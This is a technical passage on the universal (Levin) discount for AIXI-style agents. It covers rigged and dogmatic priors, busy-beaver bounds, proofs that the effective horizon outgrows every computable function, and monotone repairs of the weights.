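But a choice between two rewards depends on the exact ratio of their weights, and changing that ratio by a constant factor can reverse the choice. For instance, doubling the weights of all even-numbered cycles and then halving all the weights to keep the total below 1 gives a discount that is just as universal in Levin's sense. The theorem therefore identifies a family of discounts, and only the choice of a machine determines a specific one.

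The constant can also be large enough to determine everything the agent does in practice. For a large number N, we can build a new machine from the old one. For each j from 1 to N, the program consisting of j − 1 ones and a zero prints j. If a program begins with N ones, the new machine runs the old one on the rest of the program. No program is the beginning of another, and the new machine can still run everything the old one could, so it is universal.

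On this machine, a number k up to N has a program of exactly k bits, and any program that goes through the old machine is longer than N bits. The weight of cycle k is therefore 2^(−k), the same as under a geometric discount with factor 1/2, whose effective horizon is one cycle. All the cycles after N together weigh at most 2^(−N), which is less than a millionth of the weight remaining 20 cycles before N. Until the last few cycles before N, the agent therefore behaves almost exactly like a geometric discounter that hardly looks beyond the next few rewards.

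After cycle N, every weight is 2^(−N) times what it was on the old machine. The ratios between weights are unchanged, so the agent becomes as far-sighted as the old machine would have made it. But with N = 10^12 and one cycle per second, this takes about 32,000 years. Nothing the agent learns can bring the date forward, because the discount is part of its goal, not a belief that evidence could correct.

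### Bad universal priors

AIXI's beliefs can be manipulated in the same way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal machines that ruin the agent's performance by changing its prior, the weights it initially gives to possible environments.

The "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. The machine that defines this prior reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Since every scrambling pattern has the same weight, all actions lead to the same expected rewards, and every way of behaving counts as optimal. The proof requires all discount weights after cycle m to be zero, so it does not cover the universal discount, whose weights are always positive.

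The "dogmatic prior" works for any discount with a finite total. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary computable policy and a small number ε. They give a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves like the agent's original mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The original mixture keeps a weight of only ε/2. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so experience never reduces its belief in the environment that punishes deviation. If the agent deviates, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), so it follows the policy whenever doing so has an expected value above ε.

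A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a poor policy. In a task that rewards correct predictions of single bits, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 earned by random guessing. A sufficiently far-sighted AIXI with the matching prior would still follow that policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Pure prediction is more robust, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors.

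The rigged discount is less harmful than a dogmatic prior in one respect, because its effect ends at cycle N, while the prior's can last indefinitely. This difference matters little if the agent does something irreversible before cycle N.

The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural, and they discuss requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short translation programs. The requirement has to hold in both directions, because the old machine can simulate the rigged discount machine with a program little longer than a description of N, and one trillion has a short description. Running the old machine's programs on the rigged one takes N extra bits, or a trillion. The indifference prior shows the same imbalance, with m extra bits.

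This defence excludes the most extreme cases, but Leike and Hutter point out that it merely shifts the choice to the reference machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried to do without one and failed. He let machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

The other weakness is that even a short translation can do a lot of damage. By Leike and Hutter's bound, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes only about log(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The discount has a similar problem. Suppose a machine prints k when it reads a 0 followed by a codeword of about log(k(k + 1)) bits, and runs the old machine after reading a hundred 1s. The translation is then only as long as about a dozen characters of text. The codewords alone give each cycle between a quarter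 and a half of its quadratic weight, 1/(k(k + 1)), while the old machine adds at most 2^(−100) in total. That is less than 1 percent of the remaining weight through cycle 10^27, so until then the agent's horizon stays roughly proportional to its age, as under the quadratic discount. At a billion cycles per second, reaching that cycle takes more than twice the present age of the universe.

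## Why does the effective horizon outgrow every computable function?

The near-harmonic discount 1/(k ln² k) has a horizon of about k², which becomes the longest in the earlier table once the agent is old enough. The weights 1/(k ln k (ln ln k)²) fall even more slowly. The total weight remaining from cycle k onward is about 1/ln ln k, which halves once ln k has grown to its square, at about cycle k^(ln k). With these weights, an agent at cycle 1,000 looks about 5 × 10^20 cycles ahead instead of a million.

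Adding another logarithm gives the next discount, and so on. These formulas apply from the first cycle at which all the logarithms are positive.

| Weight γ_k | Remaining weight, about | Horizon, about | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k ln² k) | 1/ln k | k² | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 1/(k ln k (ln ln k)²) | 1/ln ln k | k^(ln k) | 5 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^82 |
| 1/(k ln k ln ln k (ln ln ln k)²) | 1/ln ln ln k | e^((ln k)^(ln ln k)) | 2 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^428 |

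A higher rung of this ladder has the longer horizon only after enough cycles have passed. At cycle 1,000, the discount in the last row has a shorter horizon than the one in the row above, and it overtakes that discount at about cycle 1,618. The next rung, which adds one more logarithm, overtakes the last row only at about cycle 10^703.

The sequence of discounts has no end, because the square-root method turns each one into another computable discount with a longer horizon. But a program can bound each of these horizons by calculating the remaining weight and searching for a later cycle at which less than half of it is left. A horizon that outgrows every computable function must therefore outgrow every horizon in the sequence.

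The remaining weight of the universal discount falls more slowly than any computable function that falls steadily to zero. Vovk (2026) gives a short proof of this well-known fact in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, using the square-root method. Take any such function f, such as 1/ln ln ln k. Its square root also falls to zero and is the remaining weight of some computable discount. By Levin's theorem, the universal discount's remaining weight is at least c · √f(k) for some positive constant c. The ratio of this weight to f(k) is therefore at least c/√f(k), which grows without bound.

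### Busy beavers

The universal discount keeps so much weight in reserve because some enormous numbers have short programs. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can print before halting if it has only n internal states. He proved that this "busy beaver" number grows faster than any computable function of n. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies versions that depend on program length instead. One of them is

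BP(n) = the largest number k with K(k) ≤ n.

This maximum exists once n is large enough that some number has a program of at most n bits, because only finitely many programs are that short.

BP also outgrows every computable function. Let g be any computable function, such as the one that maps n to a tower of n tens, 10^(10^(10^...)). A program can print g(n) + 1 from n and a fixed set of instructions. Since n takes at most about log n + 2 log log n bits, the complexity of g(n) + 1 is below n for all large enough n, and BP(n) is then larger than g(n). For n = 1,000,000, the delta code of n has 28 bits, so BP(1,000,000) exceeds a tower of a million tens if the instructions fit into the other 999,972 bits.

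*Random semicomputable reals revisited* also interprets BP(n), up to a constant shift in n, as the longest time that any program of at most n bits runs before halting. Anyone who could compute an upper bound on BP could therefore decide which programs halt by running each one for that long.

Cycle BP(n) has a weight of at least 2^(−n) by definition, so the remaining weight is at least 2^(−n) at every cycle up to BP(n), however little most of those cycles weigh. Suppose the shortest program for 10^(10^(10^100)) has 1,000 bits, which is probably far too many. At that cycle, the universal discount's remaining weight is still at least 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), while the near-harmonic discount's is about 10^(−10^100).

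The weight of cycle BP(n) is only a lower bound on the remaining weight, since all the later cycles count too. Andreev therefore defines BP′(n) as the cycle after which the remaining weight is less than 2^(−n). His results place it between two values of BP:

BP(n) ≤ BP′(n) ≤ BP(n + K(n) + c),

where c is a constant. For n = 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17 bits plus a constant. The extra term is necessary, because for some n, as Péter Gács had already proved, BP′(n) exceeds even BP(n + log n).

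The difference in weight is modest. Vovk restates Andreev's bounds using the simplest number still to come. If that number has complexity μ, the remaining weight is 2^(−μ) up to a factor that grows at most like a power of μ. But a few bits can make an enormous difference in time. For any computable function f, adding a fixed instruction to apply f turns a program for BP(n) into a program for f(BP(n)), so BP(n + c) is at least f(BP(n)) for some constant c.

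### No computable function bounds the horizon

Hutter left unproved the claim that the effective horizon outgrows every computable function. The busy beaver function is enough to prove the weakest version of this claim, which is that no computable function is an upper bound on the horizon at every cycle.

Suppose there were such a bound. Then there would be an increasing computable function f such that, from any cycle k, the remaining weight halves by cycle f(k). Let t_0 be cycle 1, and let t_1, t_2 and so on be the successive cycles at which the remaining weight has halved again. Then t_1 is at most f(1), t_2 is at most f(f(1)), and t_j is at most f applied j times to 1. A program can compute this upper limit on t_j from j.

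The remaining weight starts at no more than 1, so after j halvings it is at most 2^(−j). But the remaining weight is at least 2^(−(j−1)) up to cycle BP(j − 1), so t_j must be later than BP(j − 1). Since BP outgrows every computable function, t_j eventually exceeds the supposed bound, which is a contradiction.

The horizon therefore exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many cycles. If it did so at only finitely many, raising the function at those cycles would give a computable bound that always holds. However, the argument does not rule out that the agent looks extremely far ahead from some cycles and hardly at all from others.

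### A fixed share of the weight lies beyond any computable date

A different argument covers every cycle. Let f be a computable function that increases with k. If a program prints i, the same program with an added instruction to apply f prints f(i), so K(f(i)) ≤ K(i) + c, where c depends on f but not on i. The cycles f(k), f(k + 1), f(k + 2) and so on are all different, and none comes before f(k). Adding up their weights gives

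Γ_{f(k)} ≥ 2^(−K(f(k))) + 2^(−K(f(k+1))) + ... ≥ 2^(−c) · Γ_k.

Vovk proves the same inequality as a lemma, also up to a constant factor, and remarks that the remaining weight depends little on the cycle at which one measures it.

None of the discounts in the ladder has this property for all computable f. Under the quadratic discount, for example, only 1/k of the weight remaining at cycle k lies beyond cycle k². Under the universal discount, the share beyond k² never falls below some fixed positive number, and the same is true of the share beyond 2^k or a tower of k tens.

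The inequality is weak because of the size of its constant. If the instruction to apply f takes 30 bits, the inequality guarantees only that about a billionth of the weight remaining at cycle k is still left at cycle f(k). The agent's horizon is then longer than f(k) − k at every cycle if we define the horizon as the time until less than a billionth of the weight is left. With the usual threshold of one half, the inequality gives no lower bound on the horizon.

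Another discount shows that this gap is real. It gives cycle BP(n) the weight 2^(−n) for each n, adding the weights if several values of BP coincide, and gives all other cycles zero weight. The remaining weight falls by at least half after each cycle BP(n), so no computable function bounds the horizon. A fixed share of the remaining weight also lies beyond f(k) at every k, because f(BP(n)) is at most BP(n + c). Yet the horizon at every cycle BP(n) is a single cycle, because that cycle has at least half of the remaining weight.

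This discount is outside Hutter's class. A program that approximated its weights from below would eventually list the cycles with positive weight, which are the values of BP. By waiting for enough different values, the program could compute a function at least as large as BP, but no such function is computable. To rule out similar drops in the universal discount, the proof has to use the fact that programs can approximate its weights from below.

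### Almost all of the weight eventually lies beyond it

The strongest version of Hutter's claim is that, for every computable function f,

Γ_{f(k)} / Γ_k → 1 as k grows.

For any computable function f, more than half of the remaining weight eventually lies beyond cycle f(k), and later more than 99 percent does. Applying this to k + f(k) shows that the effective horizon exceeds f(k) at all but finitely many cycles. This holds for any fixed threshold, not just one half. An agent that stops planning at a computable date therefore eventually ignores nearly all of the remaining weight. It also means that a sufficiently late agent can explore for any computable length of time and lose almost none of that weight.

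The result follows in two stages from known theorems about random numbers. The first stage shows that each single cycle, however simple, eventually weighs very little compared with all later cycles combined. The second extends this to long blocks of cycles.

#### Chaitin's halting probability

The random number is the halting probability Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced. It is the probability that the universal machine halts when fair coin tosses choose the bits of its program, so it equals the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs that halt, where ℓ is the program's length.

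Running all programs in parallel approximates Ω from below. Let Ω_k be the total weight of the programs that halt within k rounds. Anyone who knows k can compute Ω_k, but not how far it is from Ω.

The digits of Ω are nevertheless as hard to describe as coin tosses. Someone who knows its first n bits can run all programs until Ω_k reaches the number those bits represent. After that, no further program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and change the first n bits. They can then list everything that programs of at most n bits print and choose the smallest number not on the list, which has complexity greater than n. Since a fixed procedure finds this number from the first n bits of Ω, those bits must have complexity at least n − c, for some constant c.

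This condition on a number's binary digits is one of several equivalent definitions of Martin-Löf randomness. Another uses tests, which are sequences of sets. The m-th set in a test has probability at most 2^(−m), and a program can gradually list the intervals that make up each set. A number fails the test if it lies in all the sets, and it is random if it fails no test. In *Randomness versus Superspeedability*, Hölzl, Janicki and colleagues (2024) give Ω as the standard example of a random number that a program can approximate from below.

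#### The ample excess lemma

The proof needs slightly more than the bound n − c. Miller and Yu (2008), in *On initial segment complexity and degrees of randomness*, proved what they call the ample excess lemma. Write X_n for the first n bits of a number X. If X is random, the sum of

2^(n − K(X_n))

over all n is finite. The terms must therefore tend to zero, so the complexity of X_n exceeds n by an amount that grows without bound. In a companion paper, Miller and Yu, in *Oscillation in the initial segment complexity of random reals*, credit this weaker consequence to Chaitin, and it is enough for the purpose here.

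We can prove the lemma by choosing the bits of X with coin tosses. X then begins with a given n-bit string σ with probability 2^(−n), in which case σ contributes 2^(n − K(σ)) to the sum. Its average contribution is therefore 2^(−K(σ)). By the Kraft inequality, these averages add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the sum exceeds 2^m with probability at most 2^(−m). A program can gradually list the numbers whose sums exceed 2^m, because its estimates of K only fall and its estimates of the sum only rise. The numbers with an infinite sum therefore fail a randomness test, so none of them is random.

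#### A single cycle becomes negligible

The claim for single cycles is that 2^(−K(k)) / Γ_{k+1} tends to zero. If it did not, infinitely many cycles k would each have at least some fixed fraction, say one tenth, of the total weight of all later cycles.

The increases from Ω_{k−1} to Ω_k form a computable discount that sums to at most 1. By Levin's theorem, each increase is at most a constant C times 2^(−K(k)). The part of Ω still missing after round k is therefore at most C · Γ_{k+1}, which is at most 10 · C · 2^(−K(k)) for the cycles in question.

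Take such a cycle, let n = K(k), and suppose for illustration that C is 8. The shortest program for k has n bits, so we can get k by running it and n from its length. From k we can compute Ω_k, which is within 80 · 2^(−n) of Ω. This leaves at most 81 candidates for the first n bits of Ω, and 7 more bits are enough to identify the correct one. So n + 7 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions, are enough to describe the first n bits of Ω.

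Changing the fraction or C changes only the constant. Only finitely many cycles have any given complexity, so infinitely many cycles k give infinitely many values of n. For all of them, the complexity of the first n bits of Ω exceeds n by at most a constant. This contradicts the ample excess lemma, so the ratio tends to zero.

The universal discount can therefore have only finitely many spikes that outweigh everything after them, unlike the earlier example with extra weight at the powers of ten.

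#### From single cycles to blocks

Now let f be any computable function. It does no harm to replace f with a larger function, so one can assume that f is increasing and that f(k) is always greater than k. Cut time into blocks at the cycles

k_1 = 1, k_2 = f(k_1), k_3 = f(k_2), ...

so that block j runs from k_j to the cycle just before k_{j+1}. If f multiplies by ten, for instance, block j contains the numbers with j decimal digits.

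The total weight of block j equals 2^(−K(j)) up to a constant factor. A program can find the block's first cycle, k_j, from j, so that cycle alone weighs at least a constant times 2^(−K(j)). A program can also approximate the weights of the blocks from below, and they add up to at most 1, so they form a discount in Hutter's class. Levin's theorem therefore limits the weight of block j to a constant times 2^(−K(j)). All the numbers with 20 digits together thus weigh as much as cycle 20, up to a factor that does not depend on the number of digits.

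The blocks therefore behave like single cycles. The weight of cycle j is a vanishing fraction of the total weight of all later cycles, and the same holds for block j and all later blocks. Hence Γ_{k_{j+1}} / Γ_{k_j} tends to 1.

It remains to deal with cycles inside a block. If k lies in block j, then f(k) comes before k_{j+2}, because f is increasing. Hence

Γ_{f(k)} / Γ_k ≥ Γ_{k_{j+2}} / Γ_{k_j}.

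The right-hand side is the product of two ratios that tend to 1, so the left-hand side also tends to 1, which completes the proof.

The proof doesn't show when the horizon overtakes a given function. The result holds even for the rigged machine described earlier, because it allows finitely many exceptions, and these can include the agent's first trillion cycles.

### Computable weights can have the same kind of horizon

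*Differences of halting probabilities* (Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye, 2016) proves a closely related result in algorithmic randomness, for computable approximations to Ω. If two computable sequences of fractions rise to Ω, the ratio of their distances from Ω at step n tends to a limit as n grows, and this limit is the same for every choice of sequences. The limit is 1, because comparing a sequence with itself gives a ratio of 1. *Extending the Limit Theorem of Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye to all reals* (Titov, 2024) states the theorem clearly and generalizes it.

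One of the two sequences can be a sped-up version of the other, with the other's f(n)th term as its nth term. By the theorem, for any computable f, the distance from Ω at step f(n) is eventually almost as large as at step n. Merkle and Titov (2024), in *A total Solovay reducibility and totalizing of the notion of speedability*, call a number speedable if some computable speed-up removes a fixed share of the distance infinitely often. Random numbers that a program can approximate from below are never speedable.

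This theorem doesn't apply directly to the universal discount, because the partial sums of the weights 2^(−K(k)) are not computable, but it does lead to a much better-behaved discount. To construct it, we run all programs in parallel and build a list of weights. Whenever a program of ℓ bits halts, we split a weight of 2^(−ℓ) into equal pieces no larger than the last weight on the list, then add them to the end. If a 3-bit program halts first, the list starts with 1/8. If a 2-bit program halts next, its weight of 1/4 becomes two more entries of 1/8. A 5-bit program then adds 1/32. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* mentions the same trick of splitting large terms.

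We can use the k-th entry of the list as the weight of cycle k. These weights can be computed by waiting for enough programs to halt, and they never increase from one cycle to the next. They sum to Ω, so the remaining weight Γ_k is the gap between Ω and a computable sequence that converges to it from below. By the limit theorem, Γ_{f(k)} / Γ_k therefore tends to 1 for every computable f, so the horizon of this discount also exceeds every computable function from some cycle on.

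The new discount also resembles the universal discount in its tail. Andreev finds that a computable series with a random total reaches any given small remainder at almost the same point as the universal weights do, so the remaining weights of the two discounts stay within a constant factor of each other at every cycle. The individual weights do not, because no computable discount can match the universal one at every cycle. The new discount spreads its weight smoothly, whereas the universal discount concentrates much of it around simple cycles.

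The total need not be random for the horizon to outgrow every computable function. *Benign approximations and non-speedability* (2023) constructs a number that is neither random nor speedable and that a program can approximate from below. A computable discount with this total has such a horizon. But the limit theorem also covers this case, so the discount's remaining weight becomes a vanishing fraction of that of the discount with total Ω. This discount is therefore not among those with the most remaining weight, despite its extremely long horizon.

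No program can compute the total of any of these discounts to a guaranteed accuracy. If a program could compute both the weights and their total, it could subtract the weights of past cycles to get the remaining weight. It could then search for a cycle at which less than half of that weight was left, which would give a computable bound on the horizon. The horizon can therefore outgrow every computable function only if the weights or their total are uncomputable, and it can do so even when the weights themselves are computable.

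## What goes wrong when the weights do not fall steadily?

Suppose an agent with the toy weights has reached cycle 999,999 and can claim a single reward of 1, either now or in any later cycle. To maximize its discounted reward, it should wait 594,324 cycles. The toy code needs 29 bits for 999,999, but cycle 1,594,323 is 3^13, which takes only 13 bits (1 for the flag, 4 for the 3 and 8 for the 13). The reward therefore counts 2^16 = 65,536 times as much then as now. No later cycle has a shorter description, but 3^14 and 3^15 also take 13 bits, so waiting until cycle 14,348,907 (3^15) would be just as good.

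The agent would still wait if the reward shrank to a thousandth of its size in the meantime. It would even give up 65,000 full-sized rewards in cycles whose numbers the code has to write out, such as 999,999, to get one full-sized reward in cycle 3^13.

With the true weights 2^(−K(k)), the agent waits for the simplest cycle still to come. The gain from waiting has no limit, because a typical cycle k has a weight below 1/k, while the next power of two has a weight of at least a constant times 1/(log k (log log k)²).

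The agent does eventually stop waiting, unlike the immortal agent. The weights tend to zero, so one of the remaining cycles always has the largest weight, and the agent claims its reward in that cycle. If the button gives a reward of (k − 1)/k in cycle k, an agent that starts in cycle 1 with the toy weights presses it in cycle 3.

### Is the preference a defect?

A designer would object that a reward is no more useful in cycle 3^13 than in the cycles before it. If the reward stands for finished work, the designer wants the work now, but the agent delays it because 3^13 has a short description and so gets a larger weight.

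Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, states the "Time Value of Money" principle, which the agent violates. If one reward stream's running total is always at least as large as another's, the principle requires an agent to value the first stream at least as highly. The agent prefers to wait until cycle 3^13 for its reward, even though claiming it in cycle 999,999 would put its total ahead until then and level afterwards. Any discount whose weights ever rise violates the principle, because moving a reward one cycle earlier can reduce its value. Monotone discounts, whose weights never rise, always satisfy it.

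Derek Parfit imagined a man with a similar preference. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pleasure and pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The blog post *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) discusses the charge that such a man draws arbitrary distinctions. For Parfit, a preference is arbitrary if no facts about the two options give a reason for it. Parfit denies that people with a purely procedural view of rationality can make this charge, since they ask only whether preferences fit together. By Parfit's test, the preference for cycle 3^13 looks arbitrary, since a short description is no reason to want a reward at that time. On the procedural view, the agent has done nothing wrong. It is even more coherent than Parfit's man, who starts to care about his pain as soon as Tuesday arrives.

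A defender of the universal discount could start from the agent's time consistency, which follows from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. At cycle 999,999, the agent is carrying out the plan it would have made for that situation in cycle 1.

The second answer is that a discount must have spikes to dominate every other discount in the class. One computable discount gives cycle 2^n the weight 1/(n(n + 1)) for each n ≥ 1, and every other cycle zero. A discount that dominates it must give cycle 2^n at least c/(n(n + 1)) for some positive constant c. If the dominating discount were monotone, each of the 2^(n−1) cycles just before 2^n would weigh at least as much as cycle 2^n. Together they would weigh at least c · 2^(n−1)/(n(n + 1)), which grows without limit as n increases, so the weights could not have a finite total. Therefore no monotone discount can be universal in Levin's sense.

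This answer is correct, but it matters only to a designer who wants to imitate discounts that favour particular cycles. The spikes don't help a designer who would use only monotone discounts.

### When average reward and discounted value agree

The spikes also break a connection between discounting and average reward. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter compares the mean reward over the first m cycles, as m grows, with the discounted value V_k of the rewards from cycle k onward, as k grows. He proves that if both converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of rewards, provided the discount is monotone and has a finite total.

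Two further theorems give conditions under which one limit guarantees the other. They use the ratio Γ_k/γ_k, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. It is the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle weighed as much as the current one.

If the quasi-horizon of a monotone discount is always at least a fixed fraction of k, then convergence of the average reward implies that the discounted value converges to the same limit. If the quasi-horizon is never more than a fixed multiple of k, then convergence of the discounted value implies that the average reward converges to the same limit. Power discounts, including the quadratic, satisfy both conditions. Geometric discounts fail the first, and near-harmonic discounts fail the second. Hutter shows that whenever a monotone discount fails one of these conditions, the corresponding implication fails for some reward sequence. A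 discount that alternates between long geometric and long near-harmonic stretches can fail both, but his main theorem still covers it.

The table shows some of his examples. "Growing runs" means one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on, while "doubling runs" have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Rewards | Discount | Average reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 1/2 | alternates between about 0.51 and 0.49 |
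| Growing runs | Geometric | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 |
| Growing runs | Quadratic | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Doubling runs | Near-harmonic | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Zero weight on all odd cycles | 1/2 | 0 |
| Growing runs | (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k² | 1/2 | about 0.34 |

The last two discounts are not monotone, and with them both limits exist but differ. The first gives no weight to exactly the cycles that bring rewards. The second is smoother, in that the ratio between neighbouring weights tends to 1, but its weights rise and fall in ever longer waves whose troughs coincide with the runs of 1s. (Hutter prints the discounted limit as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, but the integrals for the weights he gives yield 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34.) The theorem can therefore fail even when neighbouring weights differ only slightly.

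Hutter's proof that the average determines the discounted value shows where monotonicity comes in. It cuts the weights into horizontal layers. Layer j has height γ_j − γ_{j+1} and covers the cycles up to j equally. Adding up the layers gives

Γ_k V_k = Σ_{j≥k} (γ_j − γ_{j+1}) (r_k + ... + r_j).

Each sum of rewards on the right is j times the mean of the first j rewards, minus k − 1 times the mean of the first k − 1. If all these means lie within ε of α, and kγ_k/Γ_k never exceeds a constant c, then V_k lies within (1 + 2c)ε of α. This calculation requires every layer to have a non-negative height. When a weight rises, the height is negative, and errors that would otherwise average out can add up.

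### Rewards at the powers of two

The universal discount fails in the same way. Let the reward be 1 in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all others. The total reward is 10 after a thousand cycles and 20 after a million, so the average reward tends to 0.

We can find the discounted value by grouping the cycles by their number of binary digits. As with the blocks in the horizon proof, the cycles with j digits together weigh 2^(−K(j)) up to a constant factor. The first of them, 2^(j−1), also has this weight on its own, up to a constant factor. Each power of two therefore has at least a fixed share s of its group's weight, however many cycles the group contains. In the toy code, for example, cycle 2^20 weighs about a sixteenth as much as the roughly one million 21-digit cycles that the code writes out combined.

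From the start of any group, V_k is at least s. Partway through a group, the agent may already have passed the power of two, but the later groups contain nearly all of the remaining weight because Γ_{f(k)}/Γ_k → 1. The discounted value therefore stays above a positive constant at every cycle, while the average reward is 0.

Hutter's main theorem assumes that both limits exist, but V_k might keep fluctuating in this example. We can make it converge by shrinking the reward at each power of two until the weighted reward is exactly s times the weight of its group. This is always possible because the power of two carries at least a fraction s of that weight. V_k then equals s at the start of every group and tends to s overall, while the average reward still tends to 0, so both limits exist but differ.

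Hutter suggested that one could perhaps relax monotonicity somewhat. Renault's *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) does so for a sequence of discounts, each rescaled to a total of 1. Instead of monotonicity, it requires that the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, tends to zero along the sequence. For a monotone discount, the total variation is the first weight. If this condition holds and the decision problem has finitely many states, the best achievable value tends to the same limit for every such sequence.

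Even if the largest weight tends to zero, the weighted average reward may not approach a single value. Renault considers a process that alternates between a state with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Spreading the weight evenly over the first n odd cycles gives an average equal to one of these rewards, and spreading it over the first n even cycles gives the other, however large n is. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) makes the same point with a similar example.

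The universal discount meets only the weaker of the two conditions. The largest weight from cycle k onward, divided by Γ_k, tends to zero as k grows. But each group of cycles contains a power of two with a fixed share of the group's weight, as well as cycles with almost none, so the weights must fall by nearly that whole share within the group. Over all later groups, these falls add up to a fixed share of the remaining weight. The total variation therefore does not tend to zero, and Renault's theorem does not apply.

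### Making the weights monotone

One possible repair is to replace each weight with the largest weight from that cycle onward. In the toy code, all 594,325 cycles from 999,999 to 3^13 would then weigh at least 2^(−13) each, so their total would exceed 72. With the true weights, every cycle up to BP(n), the largest number with a program of at most n bits, would weigh at least 2^(−n). The total would therefore be at least 2^(−n) · BP(n) for every n, and since this bound grows without limit, the total would be infinite.

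The other way is to lower each weight to the smallest one so far:

γ̂_k = min_{i≤k} 2^(−K(i)).

These weights never rise, and they never exceed the original ones, so their total is finite. A program can still approximate them from below, because the smallest of k rising estimates also rises.

They are also the largest weights of this kind. Let γ be any monotone, lower semicomputable discount. By Levin's theorem, c · γ_i is at most 2^(−K(i)) for every i and some positive constant c. For any i up to k, γ_k is at most γ_i, so c · γ_k is at most 2^(−K(i)). As this holds for all those i, c · γ_k is at most γ̂_k. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the same result in terms of the largest complexity of any number up to k, and proves that this complexity equals log k + K(⌊log k⌋) up to an additive constant. Here ⌊log k⌋ is log k rounded down. Up to a constant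 factor, then,

γ̂_k = 1/(k · 2^(K(⌊log k⌋))).

The first half of the proof gives a short program for printing any number up to k. The program contains the number of binary digits in k, in self-delimiting form, followed by the digits of the number to be printed, with leading zeros if it is shorter than k. This takes at most about log k + K(⌊log k⌋) bits. The other half uses the numbers with one binary digit fewer than k. There are at least k/4 of them, all smaller than k. Their total weight is at most a constant times 2^(−K(⌊log k⌋)), since changing the digit count by one changes its complexity by at most a constant. At least one of them therefore weighs no more than their average, which is at most a constant times the right-hand side of the formula.

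In the toy code, the repair leaves the weight of cycle 999,999 at 2^(−29) and lowers the weight of cycle 3^13 from 2^(−13) to 2^(−30), so the agent now claims its reward at once.

#### The horizon survives

The repair removes the spikes, and the repaired remaining weight Γ̂_k is still at least c · Γ_k for some positive constant c. The cycles with j digits originally weigh 2^(−K(j)) in total, up to a constant factor. After the repair, about 2^j cycles weigh about 2^(−j) · 2^(−K(j)) each, so their total is the same up to a constant factor.

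Now take any increasing computable function f with f(k) greater than k. Every repaired weight is at most the original one, so the repaired weight between cycles k and f(k) is at most Γ_k − Γ_{f(k)}. Dividing by Γ̂_k gives

1 − Γ̂_{f(k)}/Γ̂_k ≤ (1/c)(1 − Γ_{f(k)}/Γ_k).

The right-hand side tends to zero, so the left-hand side does too. So the effective horizon of the monotone version also eventually exceeds every computable function.

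This long horizon also satisfies the condition under which, by Hutter's theorem, the average reward determines the discounted value. About k/2 cycles lie between k/2 and k, and each weighs at least γ̂_k. Together they have a vanishing share of the remaining weight, because doubling is computable. The ratio kγ̂_k/Γ̂_k therefore tends to zero, although the theorem only requires it to stay bounded. Whenever the average reward converges, the discounted value now converges to the same limit. With rewards at the powers of two, both limits are 0.

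The same argument works for any monotone discount whose horizon eventually outgrows every computable function. One example is the discount built earlier by splitting the weights of halting programs into equal pieces.

Hutter showed that when the quasi-horizon grows faster than any multiple of k, as it does here, the discounted value can converge even if the average reward does not. The agent looks so far ahead that longer and longer good and bad periods can balance out in its valuation, while the running mean never settles.

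### An agent that does not know its lifetime

Taking the minimum may look like a patch, but nearly the same weights follow from a natural assumption about lifetimes. Suppose the agent will run for m cycles, does not know m, and gives each possible lifetime the prior weight 2^(−K(m)). It wants the highest expected average reward over its lifetime. If it lives for m cycles, each reward up to cycle m contributes 1/m of its size to the average. The reward of cycle k therefore gets the total weight

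δ_k = Σ_{m≥k} 2^(−K(m))/m.

These weights never rise, because each new cycle only removes a term from the sum. Their total equals the sum of 2^(−K(m)) over all lifetimes m, because the weight of each lifetime is divided equally among its m cycles. A program can approximate the weights from below. They therefore form a monotone discount in Hutter's class, and δ_k is at most a constant times γ̂_k.

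A single term of the sum gives the reverse bound. Let 2^n be the first power of two that is at least k. It is less than 2k, and its complexity exceeds that of ⌊log k⌋ by at most a constant. The term for lifetime m = 2^n is therefore at least a constant times 1/(k · 2^(K(⌊log k⌋))). So δ_k and γ̂_k agree up to a constant factor.

In this version, a simple number marks a likely time for the agent to stop, rather than a good time to receive a reward. The spikes become steps, with δ_k dropping by at least a fixed share just after each power of two, because the agent has survived past one of its more likely stopping times.

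Every monotone discount has an interpretation of this kind. Neyman notes that non-increasing weights w_k with a total of 1 are always a mixture of averages over the first n cycles, in which the average over n cycles has the weight

λ_n = n(w_n − w_{n+1}).

These are Hutter's horizontal layers again. For δ_k the formula returns 2^(−K(n)), the prior the derivation started from. For the quadratic discount it gives 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so an agent using that discount behaves as if it had probability 2/(n + 1) of living for at least n cycles. The universal discount has no such interpretation because its weights sometimes rise, and the formula then assigns a negative probability to a lifetime.

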